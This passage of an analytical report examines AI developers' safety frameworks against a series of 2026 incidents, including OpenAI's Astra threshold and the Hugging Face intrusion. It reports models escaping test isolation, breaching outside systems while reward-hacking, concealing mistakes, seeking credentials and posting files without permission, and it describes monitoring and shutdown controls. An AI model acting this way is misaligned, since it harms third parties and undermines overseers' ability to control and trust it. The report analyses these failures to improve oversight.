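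The method also starts from four named threats, which seems odd for an alternative to threat-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues dropped likelihood from the usual ranking but kept severity, choosing the classes they considered most severe. A financial crash caused by automated trading might not fit any of the four, in which case varying the details within each class would not reveal it. They reply that the choice of classes and questions always limits what planners can find, that another team would choose differently, and that they have stated their choices openly. This is a good defense of the method as capabilities-based planning in Davis's sense, since he also began with named scenarios, but the method still doesn't protect against threats that nobody has named.

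### Money and timing

A ministry using this matrix could end up with a long list of valid needs and no budget, as the officers who ran JCIDS did. The externalities scale covers the harm from using a capability, and its lowest level includes actions whose only drawbacks are financial and operational. An emergency telephone list and a billion-pound reserve data center could therefore both get the best score. Mengesha and colleagues say the coarse ratings are meant to give a robust order of priority, and that dividing money between threat classes requires a further judgment. A minister would need at least a price for each capability before using the matrix as Davis intended.

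Mengesha and colleagues also deliberately leave out triggers, so the matrix identifies which capabilities to hold but not when to start paying for the ones a country doesn't need yet. Governments could use AI developers' capability thresholds to decide when to start on some of them, provided that they set their own triggers early enough to finish building what they need. They do want governments to agree in advance on signs that would prompt them to revise the scenarios and ratings, because the US government's 15 planning scenarios kept shaping its list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

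## April to December 2026: AI incidents test the frameworks

Between April and December 2026, AI developers had to apply their frameworks to models that were very good at hacking. In April, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra. Anthropic also disclosed several accidents in its own testing.

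These events can be sorted by whether the threat was on the developer's list, whether the framework applied at the stage where the harm arose, and whether a response was ready, because each kind of gap needs a different fix.

| Event | Threat listed? | Framework applied at that stage? | Response ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No, Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking | There was no rule to apply | Yes, Anthropic restricted access anyway |
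| Hugging Face intrusion | Partly | Mostly not, because it began in internal testing | No, staff had warnings but let the tests continue |
| Astra | Yes | Yes, OpenAI's top level covers development | Partly, OpenAI built many of the controls after work had stopped |
| Anthropic's test accidents | Partly | Partly | Slow in at least one case |

### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave access only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Its testers had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without a person's help. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

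In a footnote to Mythos Preview's system card, the safety report that accompanies a major model, Anthropic writes that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's threat models cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low across all of these, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Someone who checked Mythos Preview only against those threats would have found no reason to hold it back.

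Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyberattacks on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. On the same day, it gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, but the shortened list was out of date almost immediately.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that it reserves the policy for the worst catastrophes and can still handle other dangers through ordinary judgment, as it did here. This arguably worked better than a rule would have, since a threshold written a year earlier might have been too high or too low.

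However, outsiders had no standard for judging when the restriction should end. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If other developers had stayed on that trend, defenders would have had about seven months before another developer's model caught up, but OpenAI was already worried about Astra after four months.

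Critics could check Anthropic's compliance with another part of the policy, which requires the company to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its latest risk report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses the company of missing this requirement. The argument depends partly on when Anthropic counted the model as deployed. Even if the critic is right, the dispute is about when a document was due. The policy did not cover the more important decision of who could use the model.

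Anthropic also took a precaution that did not depend on one specific threat. Before giving many employees an early version of the model, it spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first review of this kind. The model passed, but Anthropic says it later found oversights in its evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's written reasoning too much.

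### A threshold that worked

OpenAI did have a threshold for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework puts a model at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

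On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. They paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

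OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On the new test, Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system.

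This is how a threat-based framework should work. OpenAI had named the danger in December 2023, well before any model was close to posing it. Once it could no longer rule the danger out, it acted without waiting for proof, even though that meant an expensive pause.

The threshold explains only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face intrusion. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28. Without the intrusion, the company might have reacted more slowly to the same test scores.

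The pause was also narrower than the halt OpenAI had promised for a Critical model without specified safeguards. The company wrote new requirements in August and let work that met them continue. The narrower pause is defensible because OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. When it did, it declared in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so the company decided both how dangerous the model was and when it was safe enough.

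OpenAI prepared for two kinds of cyber harm, one in which a criminal uses Astra and one in which Astra takes unauthorized actions with no criminal involved. For criminal use, it reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so this calculation is mainly a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

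For the second kind, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI based the test on an incident it had just investigated, so the result may not show how Astra would behave in different situations.

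The safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they need. To measure their full ability, it runs some of these tests with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. In July 2026, models in such a test got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached parts of OpenAI's internal research systems, Hugging Face's systems and some other outside services. They obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

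The models attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, though no one had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the problematic behavior came from 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for this kind of cheating.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert in June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, before discovering that its own models were responsible for the breach.

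| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models in testing reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| July 10–12 | Models get into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
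| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and says so publicly |

Once staff understood the problem, they took two days to identify the cause and disclose it. The delay came before that, with 13 days between the June alert and the first steps against Hugging Face, and 22 days between the alert and the decision to begin halting tests. On paper, OpenAI had the response capabilities it needed: a monitoring tool, people on call and an incident response plan. But the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know how significant their colleagues' observations in May were.

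Whether OpenAI's list included the threat depends on how one describes it. OpenAI classed hacking as a tracked category but undermining safeguards as only a research category. The company's separate governance framework did list loss of control.

The stage at which safeguards apply is a clearer problem, because the High level requires them only before release. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High for hacking and describes the research model as comparable in scale. If the research model was also at High, most of the required safeguards would not have applied until release, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The governance framework mainly covers models the company has released, and only some internal use. Outside rules may have had the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting duties might not apply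 to an internal model.

The threat-based method added to the danger here. A framework built on capability thresholds requires someone to measure dangerous abilities, and the most informative hacking test uses a strong model with weak restraints. As models improve, the test more closely resembles the event it is supposed to prevent. Biologists who handle dangerous viruses have the same problem and treat the laboratory itself as a hazard.

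Isolation, monitoring and the decision to stop a run all failed in this incident, and they would be just as necessary with a more dangerous model. That makes OpenAI's framework harder to defend, even though the damage was far below what it treats as severe and it was never meant to prevent harm on that scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

### What OpenAI changed

Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not every training run or test in which models used tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the unmonitored model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

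OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that monitoring would cover all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, plus every use of Astra with tools. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot dismiss the most serious alerts within another 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

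A monitored job that needs 1,000 chips would therefore need about 200 more. This is expensive, but it lets OpenAI respond without having to predict what a model will do wrong. The same system can monitor for data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. The 30-minute rule also makes stopping the default, so staff now have to justify continuing an evaluation, which they did not have to do in June.

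Deciding to stop a run takes much longer than stopping it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on measures OpenAI described on November 18, says research runs can be halted within 35 seconds of an order. If a model is about to enter another company's system, almost all of the delay will come from people reading the alert. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove that delay but also stop more harmless work by mistake.

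In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and put files on public websites without asking. None of the incidents was as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI set a target of reporting future cases within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, or 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer and have no fixed deadline. The deadlines are useful, but they will often not cover the largest incidents.

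It is less clear who inside OpenAI now has an overall view of the risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for each area all reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By both accounts, senior staff in different teams handle biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement can work well for listed threats, but a problem that starts as an odd alert in a research system may take longer to reach someone who recognizes it as a safety problem.

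### A framework still under revision

OpenAI also decided that its Preparedness Framework was no longer enough. It wants an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version, and says it will revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release. It does not appear to have published the revision by early December.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run of the kind that had caused trouble. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of model capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Under this approach, a developer would have to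 show that training is safe whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The argument could still omit a threat that no one had listed, but reviewers could ask about isolation and shutdown without first agreeing on what the model might do.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release, followed by incident response and disclosure. This directly addresses the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. According to 日本時事新聞, training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share.

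Like FEMA's base plan, this arrangement does not start from a list of threats. But a company can describe its practices in a blog post without committing to continue them. Until OpenAI puts these measures in a framework, outsiders will struggle to tell which are promises and which are only current practice.

### Anthropic's own accidents

Two of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed similar cases in which models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four such cases. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged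 this behavior reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it.

Anthropic's policy only partly covers the test accidents. It includes sabotage by AI systems, but Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview concentrates on a model tampering with the organization that uses it, for example by altering the results of safety research, while the accidents harmed outsiders. The mismatch was more in the type of threat than in the stage of development, since the assessment does consider models used inside Anthropic. The policy therefore covers more of the development process than OpenAI's High level did.

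The immediate fault was that someone had connected a test to the wrong network, a much simpler problem than a misaligned superintelligence. A checklist or a second person verifying the connection might have prevented it, whether or not the model was misaligned.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a broad and simple measure that did not depend on the cause of each case. Philadelphia police, who had received a false tip from a model in July, criticized Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune.

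### Attacks that ordinary security would stop

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organizations defend their computers, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks used existing methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

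This strongly supports general preparation. A hospital that installs updates promptly, limits who can log in and keeps working backups does not need to know which model an attacker is using. A developer's threshold cannot protect the hospital from an open model that another company released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes that governments help fix decades-old security weaknesses, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

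Even if good practice stops nearly all attacks, more attempts still mean more intrusions. If it stops 98 percent, 1,000 attempts a month produce 20 intrusions, and 10,000 produce 200. Many organizations also don't follow good practice, which is why they became victims. And the agency could only describe attacks that someone had noticed. Its finding is weak evidence about a model like Astra, which can discover flaws that no update has fixed yet, so it does not make the Critical threshold unnecessary.

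Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented the labs' own accidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, partly agreed. He said the company had lacked sufficient controls, but its models had also improved faster than it expected. The models at Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, which ordinary updates would not have fixed. Better isolation, fewer exposed credentials and a quicker response to the first warnings could still have limited the damage.

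### Two readings of the failures

The events of these months can support the view that the danger arose from sources the lists did not cover. Most of the threat models involved a person who wanted to do harm and had a model to use, but the Hugging Face intrusion began with employees running a safety test. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI had underestimated its model also suggests that a longer list would have been of limited help. On this view, developers should put more of their effort into monitoring, isolation and shutdown procedures that work even when they have misjudged the model.

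Alternatively, OpenAI may have had the right list of dangers but applied it too narrowly. The list included hacking, and the company's public products already had safeguards against it. In later tests with the setup used for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Even the 2025 version of the framework discussed misalignment during internal use. The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed that discussion but complained that it committed the company to little. If so, OpenAI mainly needed to use the same protections earlier.

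The second reading fits OpenAI's experience better, although the company's evidence is partly hindsight. OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behavior, so their success on the old records does not show how well they would have detected behavior the company had not anticipated. The first reading fits Mythos Preview better, because extending Anthropic's policy to earlier stages would not have produced a rule about hacking.

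Neither reading accounts for what happened on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and a person looked at it, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. It could test them by raising a realistic false alarm at night without telling the staff on duty.
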